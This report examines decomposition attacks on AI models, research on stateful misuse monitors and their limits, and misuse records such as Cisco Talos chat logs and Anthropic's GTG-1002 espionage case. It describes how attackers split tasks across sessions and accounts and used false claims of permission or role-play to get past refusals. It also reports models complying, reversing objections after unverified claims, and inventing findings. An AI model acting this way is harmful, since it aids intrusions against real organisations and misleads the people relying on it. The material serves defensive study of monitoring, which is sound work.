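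The other axes would have scored above zero. Fable reportedly found bugs in at least four programs, so the technique had some breadth. Asking a model to fix code takes no special skill with language models, but people did part of the later work by hand, which suggests a middling score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability was high even before the press described the technique, because programmers make such requests every day.

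These scores make the result fragile. If the technique had found even one kind of flaw that other available tools miss, capability gain would no longer be zero, and the other three axes would count. That small change in one judgement might then raise the bypass from "Informational" to a middle level or higher. Anthropic's retests couldn't rule this out because they covered only the flaws in the report.

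The reasons for raising a score don't clearly apply. The report contained no new critical flaw, and in less than three weeks Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique. A scorer would have grounds to go higher if the more powerful workaround that unnamed officials described exists and works together with this one. It's also unclear whether anyone may raise a score after a zero for capability gain has ended the process.

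The scale would not have satisfied the official who told Axios that the strength of the model was what mattered. None of the four axes measures what a model could do if the next person asked for something harder. A scorer can consider that only by testing the technique on harder tasks or by using the discretion to raise the level. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the axis that can end the scoring measures whether a bypass gives attackers anything new. That is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic choose the test code, though it doesn't make the axis wrong.

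## Can a monitor with memory tell misuse from ordinary work?

A severity score is useful after someone has reported a bypass. To stop staged work in progress, a developer needs a stateful monitor, which remembers earlier requests and can connect the stages. In published tests, stateful monitors catch more divided tasks than stateless safeguards. How well they avoid flagging harmless users depends mainly on whether those users want the same things as the attackers and whether the monitor can see all the related requests.

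### Reading a conversation as it grows

A *sequential monitor* is usually a language model that rereads a conversation each time the conversation gets longer. It works in a loop:

1. The user sends a message, or the assistant replies or makes a tool call.
2. The monitor reads everything up to that point and gives it a suspicion score, for instance from 1 to 10.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the system stops the conversation or refers it to a human reviewer.
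4. Otherwise the conversation continues, and the monitor scores it again after the next message.

Suppose the threshold for blocking is 7, and a stateless safeguard, which judges each request separately, scores five requests 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3. It allows them all. A sequential monitor scores the accumulated work, so it might give 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 and stop the conversation at the fifth request. To set the threshold, the developer runs the monitor on harmless conversations and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false blocks within a set limit.

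*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper by Chen, Joshi and colleagues, makes the optimistic case for this design, concluding that defending against decomposition attacks is "surprisingly easy". It introduced DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering general agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version divided into harmless-looking parts. The divided versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A small monitor with carefully written instructions achieved a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and it cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random tasks and used automated attacks.

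Part of that ease comes from the scoring. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that DecomposedHarm credits any flag at or before the step that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that stops a conversation at the first message therefore scores as well as one that waits for evidence.

Pramod and colleagues built a stricter test from 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks in the same dataset. A Gemma 4 model turned each list of requests into a full transcript by writing the agent's replies and simulating its tools. For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that achieves the goal. The monitor's first flag counts as timely if it falls inside this window.

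The table gives results for monitors that also ran on Gemma 4. The ranking score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. In the last two columns, the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Ranking score | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag was timely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
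| The whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The assistant's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotes that another step picks out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Memory clearly improved detection, but the monitor that judged the whole conversation usually flagged too early. Its 17% timing figure somewhat understates its performance, because many of the early flags fell on the user's message just before the window opened. Allowing for this makes it comparable to the monitor that judges actions. Even so, no monitor was timely in more than half of the harmful conversations. The timing figures would have been about 12 points lower on average if the researchers had set the thresholds on separate data.

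Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In security work, such steps are often the review and repair that a defender wants. The 10% budget is also generous, at more than twice the share of sessions that Fable 5's safeguards affected at launch.

The monitors also flagged transcripts in which the assistant had refused at the first harmful step. On most of the models tested, monitors instructed to judge the assistant's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts, which suggests that they respond partly to how a subject sounds. The timing results are less certain than the detection results, because a language model marked where each harm window opened. When a second model marked 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in 67.5% of them.

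### Reading the answer before the user does

The sequential monitor in the DecomposedHarm paper reads only the user's requests, but the danger can depend on the reply. For example, a test of a patch may or may not amount to an exploit. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the assistant's draft before the user sees it.

At each turn, TurnGate receives the earlier exchanges, the new request and the draft answer, and either passes or blocks the draft. Its target is the earliest turn at which the user would have enough to carry out a harmful aim:

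t* = the first turn at which the earlier exchanges, the current request and the draft answer are together sufficient for the aim

Blocking before t* cuts off a conversation that is still safe, and blocking after it is too late. t* can differ between two users who ask the same questions, because the model may give one of them general explanations and the other working details.

Shen and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. They generated 20 conversations for each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless aims. The harmless conversations used much the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones, so the model could not succeed by reacting to technical terms alone. Training rewarded it for passing drafts before t* and for blocking at t*, and penalised early blocks, missed blocks and blocks in harmless conversations.

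| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked too early | Harmful: blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor using Qwen3-4B | 89.8% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Sequential monitor using GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

The sequential monitor here follows the DecomposedHarm design but did far worse than in the original paper. The attacks in this dataset adapted to the assistant's replies, and the harmless conversations were much harder to tell from the harmful ones. TurnGate also had an advantage over the other monitors in the table because it was the only one trained on this dataset.

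TurnGate made many errors in its own evaluation. It blocked about one in six harmless conversations. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. It did not reduce attack success in the malware and hacking category of another benchmark. Attackers succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of attempts and in nearly 68% after five.

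In the training data, a harmless conversation has no t* because the person's aim was harmless from the start. This works only if harmless aims lead to different answers from harmful ones, but a maintainer and an attacker who ask for the same repair could receive the same answer.

### Connecting separate conversations

A sequential monitor cannot accumulate evidence if each part of a task arrives in a new conversation. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, propose a defence in which the provider keeps a bank of past queries. When a new query arrives, a small *retriever* finds the stored queries most likely to serve the same purpose. A language model then reads them together with the new query and judges what task they seem to support.

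Ordinary search tools match queries by subject or wording, which is a poor guide to purpose. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, which are different subjects with little shared wording. Liao and colleagues trained their retriever to place questions that serve the same purpose close together. With 22 million parameters, it found more of the related queries than general-purpose retrievers over 25 times its size.

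They tested the full defence on divided tasks from the DecomposedHarm researchers, after rewording the queries. With one retrieved query as context, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recognised 49.5% of the queries that belonged to harmful tasks. With five, it recognised 76.5%, close to the 77.5% it achieved when they gave it five queries actually from the same task.

About 91% of the queries the defence flagged were part of harmful tasks, but this figure depends on how common such queries were in the test. If they made up half of the total, the defence wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. If only one query in 1,000 were part of a harmful task, the same error rates would produce nearly 100 false alarms for every correct flag.

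Retrieval also became less reliable when unrelated people asked similar questions. Among 50,000 real user queries, the retriever's first result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% after the researchers added five similar queries from other tasks for each test query. Adding queries from 24 competing tasks had a much smaller effect. The drop caused by similar queries is a bad sign for software security, where many people ask similar questions about the same popular programs. Liao and colleagues propose the method for selecting cases to review, and warn that it could combine a harmless user's unrelated queries into what looks like a plot. The method also requires the provider to keep and search sensitive histories, and it may miss tasks that someone has spread over several accounts.

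*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, describes a monitor for that last case. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from all accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together. This last step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

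The monitor tested by Brown and colleagues caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, but its advantage shrank as more harmless traffic diluted the attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, which proposes testing whether a whole batch of prompts differs statistically from harmless traffic, identifies the same problem. The harmless traffic in Brown and colleagues' test came from general coding and web tasks, so the monitor had to distinguish hacking from programming. This is easier than distinguishing an attacker from a defender who wants the same code.

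*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no account information. If the wording of a new request nearly matches that of a stored one, TwinGate gives it the same verdict. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its likely purpose closely matches that of a stored one. To compare purposes, it uses a model trained to place the parts of a harmful task close together and to keep harmless requests away from them.

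On a dataset of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false-block rate below 0.2%. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the user typically already had one or two answers. TwinGate can process more than 1,700 requests a second, and one graphics processor could store 6 million past requests before the system slowed sharply. At full speed, it would reach that limit in about an hour, but accuracy held up when TwinGate merged similar old requests and stored a quarter as many.

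These figures are impressive, but most of the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions. Few of those users would have wanted the same things as the attackers. A false-block rate of 0.2% in such traffic is weak evidence of how often TwinGate would wrongly block a security team.

### A limit that better models cannot remove

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as TwinGate, proves that every system of this kind can fail to detect misuse when the requests come from several accounts that the service cannot connect.

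Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. In one case, a single person controls all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer. In the other, three strangers each need one piece for their own harmless work. The text, order, timing and account details are identical in both cases, so a monitor that has only this information must treat them alike. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first case. Blocking any one of them would stop the attack, but it would also turn away a harmless customer in the second case.

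A more capable monitor would have the same problem, because summaries, risk scores, draft answers and the model's internal activity all derive from the same requests and would be identical in both versions. A monitor that reads the draft answer, as TurnGate does, can change what the service delivers, but the draft doesn't show who will combine the answers.

The proof concerns decomposition. When a request is staged within one conversation, it is already clear that one user receives every answer, and only the user's purpose is uncertain. Similar reasoning would apply if a maintainer and an attacker had exactly the same conversation, but Sun and colleagues did not try to prove anything about that case.

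They also calculated what protection costs. An attack fails if the attacker lacks a single necessary piece, so the cheapest defence is to block the piece that the fewest harmless users want. Since the attacker's request looks like theirs, the monitor has to block all of them. If the attacker has one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate that a monitor can guarantee across all tasks is:

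lowest attack success rate = 1 − B / D

B is the number of harmless requests the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Once B reaches D, the rate is zero. In the researchers' dataset of 11,393 harmless requests, D is 1,998, or 17.5%. A developer who accepts false blocks on 1% of these requests can block about 114, which gives a rate of 1 − 114 / 1,998, or about 94%. Even a monitor that interpreted every request correctly could not guarantee a lower rate.

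### Familiar users and repeated attempts

The 17.5% figure assumes that harmless requests also come from accounts the service has never seen. A useful defence is possible if the monitor can recognise harmless users. If the harmless users who want a certain piece of code are established customers who often ask for it, and the attacker uses new accounts, the monitor can refuse that piece to newcomers and allow it for everyone else. In the researchers' dataset, this stopped every attack while refusing only 0.80% of the harmless requests, provided the attacker had just one attempt.

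Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. Sun and colleagues generated 800 intermediate arrangements and applied a rule against newcomers, with false blocks limited to 1%. The median attack success rate was 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten arrangements. How much memory helps a monitor therefore depends heavily on how its customers' traffic is arranged, which the monitor's developer doesn't control.

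Retries remove most of this advantage. The monitor has to block every attempt at the piece, and harmless newcomers also retry after a block, which adds to the false blocks. With the same 1% limit, the attack success rate in the favourable arrangement rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The attacker also learns from each decision whether a request got through, while the service doesn't learn whether the person it blocked was an attacker.

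Some of this increase depends on how the developer counts false blocks. The figures above count every blocked request, including repeats by the same person. If the limit applied only to harmless users who are blocked on every try, the formula would give the same attack success rate for any number of retries.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested working systems. They wrote programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose, which two commercial models refused outright, and divided each task into pieces that a model would supply separately. Their main dataset has 91 tasks and 365 pieces. For comparison, they collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They ran the resulting code to check that it did the same job, so an attacker's request and its harmless matches differed only in where the answer went.

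They also assembled 1.5 million ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The researchers compared ten policies, including one with no defence and one that was told which piece each request would supply. The table shows the results for six of them on the 21 tasks reserved for the main evaluation, with one attempt per piece.

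| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked | Within both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Grouping across accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Running summary, adapted from the DecomposedHarm monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Matching each request to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | No |
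| Exact knowledge of every piece, with one memory for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | No |

No policy both met the caps and stopped the attacks. The policy with exact knowledge stopped them all, but only by blocking more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. This happened because a memory shared by all accounts links requests from unrelated users as if they were working together. When the policy kept a separate memory for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but also failed to stop any attacks from new accounts.

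On 11 unfamiliar families of tasks, the monitor with a running summary let only 2.5% of attacks succeed, but it also blocked 64.7% of the matched harmless requests. The attack success rate alone would make it look like a much better safeguard than it was.

The researchers also checked that their benchmark could show when a defence worked. In a setup that favoured the defender, two policies stayed within the caps at most settings and limited attackers' average success rates to about 9% and zero. After a single retry, both averages rose to nearly 99%.

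The results for particular systems may be too pessimistic. All the adapted language-model judges had only 2 billion parameters and received short excerpts of each request, so the grouping and summary policies might do better with stronger models. TwinGate could block more with a lower threshold, but the settings that met the 1% cap on matched requests blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated traffic. The main conclusion doesn't depend on weak judges, because the policy with exact knowledge made no mistakes about what each request would supply.

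### What the caps mean in practice

The two caps apply to different users, so a developer has to combine them to estimate false blocks overall. Sun and colleagues give a formula for this:

total false-block rate = s × m + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of harmless requests that match part of an attack, m is their false-block rate, and u is the false-block rate for all other harmless requests. If s is 2% and m and u are at their caps of 1% and 0.5%, the total is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.51%, or 5,100 false blocks per million harmless requests. Of these, 200 affect people who asked for something an attacker might want, and 4,900 affect people whose requests had nothing to do with the protected tasks.

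A low total can hide frequent false blocks for a small group of customers. If the developer raised m to 17.5%, the level needed to stop every single-attempt attack in the researchers' dataset, the total would rise only to 0.84%. Most customers would notice no difference, but people who regularly ask for these pieces would have more than one in six of those requests blocked. A security company might have a much larger s than the general public. If half of its requests matched parts of attacks, about 9% of all its requests would be falsely blocked.

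### What could still work

The proof covers only monitors that rely on visible traffic, so it no longer applies if a developer uses information from elsewhere or limits what users can do. Reliable information about who users are would help most directly. In the test, a monitor given the identity of whoever would combine the answers stopped every attack with no false blocks, because it could wait until one party was about to receive the last missing piece.

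Access programmes that verify users provide some of this information, but they can't show whether two verified people are working together. The perfect result also depended on the test having no harmless users who wanted all the pieces of a task. A maintainer who reviews code, explains a flaw and tests the repair may need all of them. For such a user, the service would still have to know whether the work was authorised.

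A provider could also make it harder to create new accounts and retry by charging for access, limiting the number of requests or requiring users to build up a reputation. These measures don't have to identify anyone, but they put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. They would have to deter a well-funded criminal without excluding a volunteer who maintains free software.

The third approach is to control how people use the answers. Sun and colleagues mention restricted tools, isolated environments and narrower authorisation. For a software repair, a service could run the test itself and report only whether the old code failed and the new code passed. The maintainer would learn whether the patch worked without receiving code that could become an exploit. This would not be enough for a researcher who has to send someone a demonstration, and it offers little protection when the answer is an explanation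 the user can simply read.

Whether these measures are worth their drawbacks depends partly on how often attackers divide work among accounts. Public collections of conversations don't show how often this happens, because they don't record who combines the answers afterwards.

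## What records of real misuse show

Attackers do divide work into stages. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, describes several examples from attackers' own chat logs, and Anthropic disclosed a much larger one in 2025. Nobody has published a count of how often this happens. In many of the Talos cases, attackers got help simply by claiming to have permission.

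### Logs that attackers left exposed

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a record of users' prompts on their computers. Talos collected such records from machines that attackers had used. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos said the attackers had exposed them online through security mistakes.

Talos sorts the activity in the logs into three groups: writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations, and looking for flaws. It calls the collection "significant" but doesn't say how many logs or attackers it includes, how analysts coded the logs, or how often each technique appeared. It gives totals only for individual cases, such as one with 64 sessions and another with two.

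Talos says that claiming to own the target is "one of the most common" ways to get past a model's safeguards, and that splitting risky work across sessions and files was also effective. It gives no frequencies, so this ranking is only its analysts' impression. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) puts splitting first, but Talos has no figures to support that order either.

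A second set of logs also contains false claims of permission. The security firm Gambit found 28 chat sessions on an exposed server associated with a ransomware group. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that the attackers repeatedly told the AI agent they were doing legitimate security tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* puts the number of victims at 10 and adds that the agent, which ran Claude Sonnet, did not always succeed.

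A stateful monitor may connect the parts of a divided task, but it can't check a claim to own a server.

### What happened when models objected

The table summarises five of the cases that Talos describes.

| Case | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic | Objected after it had built the basic tool | The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
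| Bulk email platform | Objected, then reversed its view after one unverified claim | A working but unreliable platform |
| Security testing by a Portuguese speaker | Refused some attacks and helped with others | About 1.9 million password guesses in one log, none successful |
| Attacks on apps inside Telegram | Refused, so the user switched to an uncensored model | At least one stolen database, with over 1,300 users |
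| Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit | Showed little or no sign of refusing | Several break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |

The flooding tool is a clear example of a staged request that turned harmful. The model asked about the targets, accepted the user's explanation and built the tool. Its objections grew stronger as later messages revealed more about the purpose, but by then the user had a basic version. The late refusals still had some effect, because this user understood little about programming and had to keep persuading the model to fix problems.

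The Portuguese speaker's sessions are closer to the sequence of review, report and build. After the model demonstrated a weakness in a website's login system, the user asked it to turn the demonstration into a tool that could find real passwords. The model built the tool, ran it and monitored its progress. In another session, the same user asked it to run a ready-made exploit against a live website, and the model refused to do so without written authorization. The model was stricter about an obvious attack than about extending work it had already done.

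Cisco Talos could not determine whether this user was an attacker. Some evidence, including a report attributed to a security company, suggested a genuine consultancy, but the user also tested passwords on shared infrastructure after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. If analysts can't determine the user's purpose from 64 sessions, a classifier that has to decide within seconds will sometimes get it wrong. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

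Hephaestus is Talos's main example of decomposition. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, so that no agent had the full objective. Talos attributes the lack of refusals to safeguards that evaluate each request separately. This explanation is plausible, and controlled tests of divided tasks have found the same effect, but Talos did not check whether the models would have refused the undivided work. Some might have agreed to it, since other models in the logs readily accepted a claim of permission.

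### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of decomposition is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

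The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for flaws, checking stolen passwords and extracting data. It assigned the tasks to separate instances of Claude, tracked the overall attack and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instances did not have the wider context.

The attackers also lied about who they were and why they wanted the work done. In its full report, Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude's cooperation, so we can't tell from this campaign how much splitting the work into small tasks contributed. Claude might have refused the same small tasks without the false story, or accepted larger ones because of it.

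Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

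Anthropic said it detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the full extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began to develop systems for detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

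This supports the case for monitoring many requests together, since no individual task had looked alarming enough to get the campaign stopped. But detection came too late to prevent some of the intrusions, and traffic that heavy is unusually easy to notice. Someone who needs six answers over a week would not generate it.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside researchers mostly questioned how independently Claude had worked. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University said that the division of tasks, the invented results and the small number of successful intrusions were believable, but that Anthropic had probably overstated the rest. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure because it is hard to link the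 stages of a complex attack without human checks. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that others suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what AI can do as a marketing tactic. Anthropic weakened its case by initially writing that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, an error it corrected the next day. Its report also contained no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams could use to look for the same attackers.

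The 80% to 90% estimate is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but the share of requests a person handles is a poor measure of their contribution. For example, choosing a target takes one decision, while scanning it may take hundreds of actions.

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial but that he was worried by how far the AI had organised them itself. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later analysis by Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also treats organisation as important. It gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although GTG-1002 used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

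### Dividing work without trying to evade a refusal

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. The group used a lead agent to split reconnaissance and work inside compromised networks into tasks and assign them to many other agents. Anyone can now download free attack frameworks that provide much of the same structure.

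But attackers may divide work so that several agents can work on different parts at once, as ordinary programmers do. Decomposition would then become more common in misuse records even if nobody were trying to get around a refusal. Either way, a safeguard that keeps no record of earlier requests receives the work in fragments.

Some attackers apparently need no elaborate preparation. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice breached 14 companies with AI agents doing the routine work. Talos, by contrast, found that novices could build tools but struggled to get much further. Both findings could be true if results vary widely among novices, or if agents do better in some kinds of attack than in others.

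Guru and colleagues studied the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, to classify what each user did. The catalogue has entries for techniques such as writing malware, which 560 of the users did, but none for using AI to link the stages of an attack. The totals therefore show what attackers wanted from Claude, but not how they divided their requests or how often.

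Attackers also use other people's accounts, which makes divided work harder to trace. In one campaign against European political organisations, one person worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Anthropic found that the attacker switched among the keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. Monitoring each account separately would reveal only part of such a campaign, mixed with a real customer's work.

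### Who ends up in the records

Talos's logs come from people who carelessly exposed their own files, and Anthropic's cases come from accounts it identified and chose to write about. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues likewise included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify.

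This selection could make the problem look smaller or larger than it is. The records could understate decomposition, because a careful attacker who spreads a task over several accounts may never appear in them, or may appear as several unrelated users. They could also make refusals look less effective than they are, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no attack to investigate.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic also doesn't find every case itself. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) describes an intrusion that Gambit's researchers reported. Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts involved.

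The organisations that publish these records have interests of their own. Anthropic benefits from showing that it catches attackers, and its 2025 report ends by recommending AI for defence. Cisco sells security products, and Biasini advised companies to distrust models' safeguards and build their own protections. Neither interest makes the findings false, but outsiders can't check how the cases were chosen because the underlying logs are mostly private. Criminals' advertising is even weaker evidence. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) relies on forum posts by a seller called Trim and has no logs, identified victims or independent test of the product.

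### Whether the attackers needed the model

A log can show that a model complied, but none of these records includes the comparison with other tools needed to establish uplift. In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift more broadly, as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of the attack. That definition measures the contribution of AI as a whole rather than that of one company's model.

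In the Telegram case, the first model was right to refuse, and its refusals took up the attacker's time and may have delayed the attack. But the attacker could get the same capability from an uncensored model, which completed the work quickly.

In one cryptocurrency-mining operation in Talos's collection, the attacker used AI throughout the wider server environment, and up to 582 hijacked machines mined at once. The recovered conversations show a model doing system administration and development work, such as repairing a login service, but they do not directly connect AI to the creation or deployment of the mining tools. Someone who knew only that the attacker had used AI and that the attack had worked might wrongly credit the model with the attack.

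The evidence that models save attackers labour is much stronger than the evidence that they give attackers new abilities. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and Anthropic says none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. But one person could do more with a model's help. Some break-ins took two or three hours, and individual attackers handled dozens of victims in parallel. Anthropic also warns against equating autonomy with harm, since people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

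A criminal who knows how to attack one company may still lack the time to attack fifty, so a model that does the routine work would help them significantly. A model that withheld only expert knowledge or finished exploits would still provide much of that help, because the routine work consists mostly of tasks that defenders also request.

These records provide little evidence about the strongest safeguards now in use. The attackers in Anthropic's September cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Fable's stricter classifiers may explain its absence from the cases, but so may its limited availability. The cases cover December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable was available to the public for less than three months of that time, with a break of nearly three weeks.
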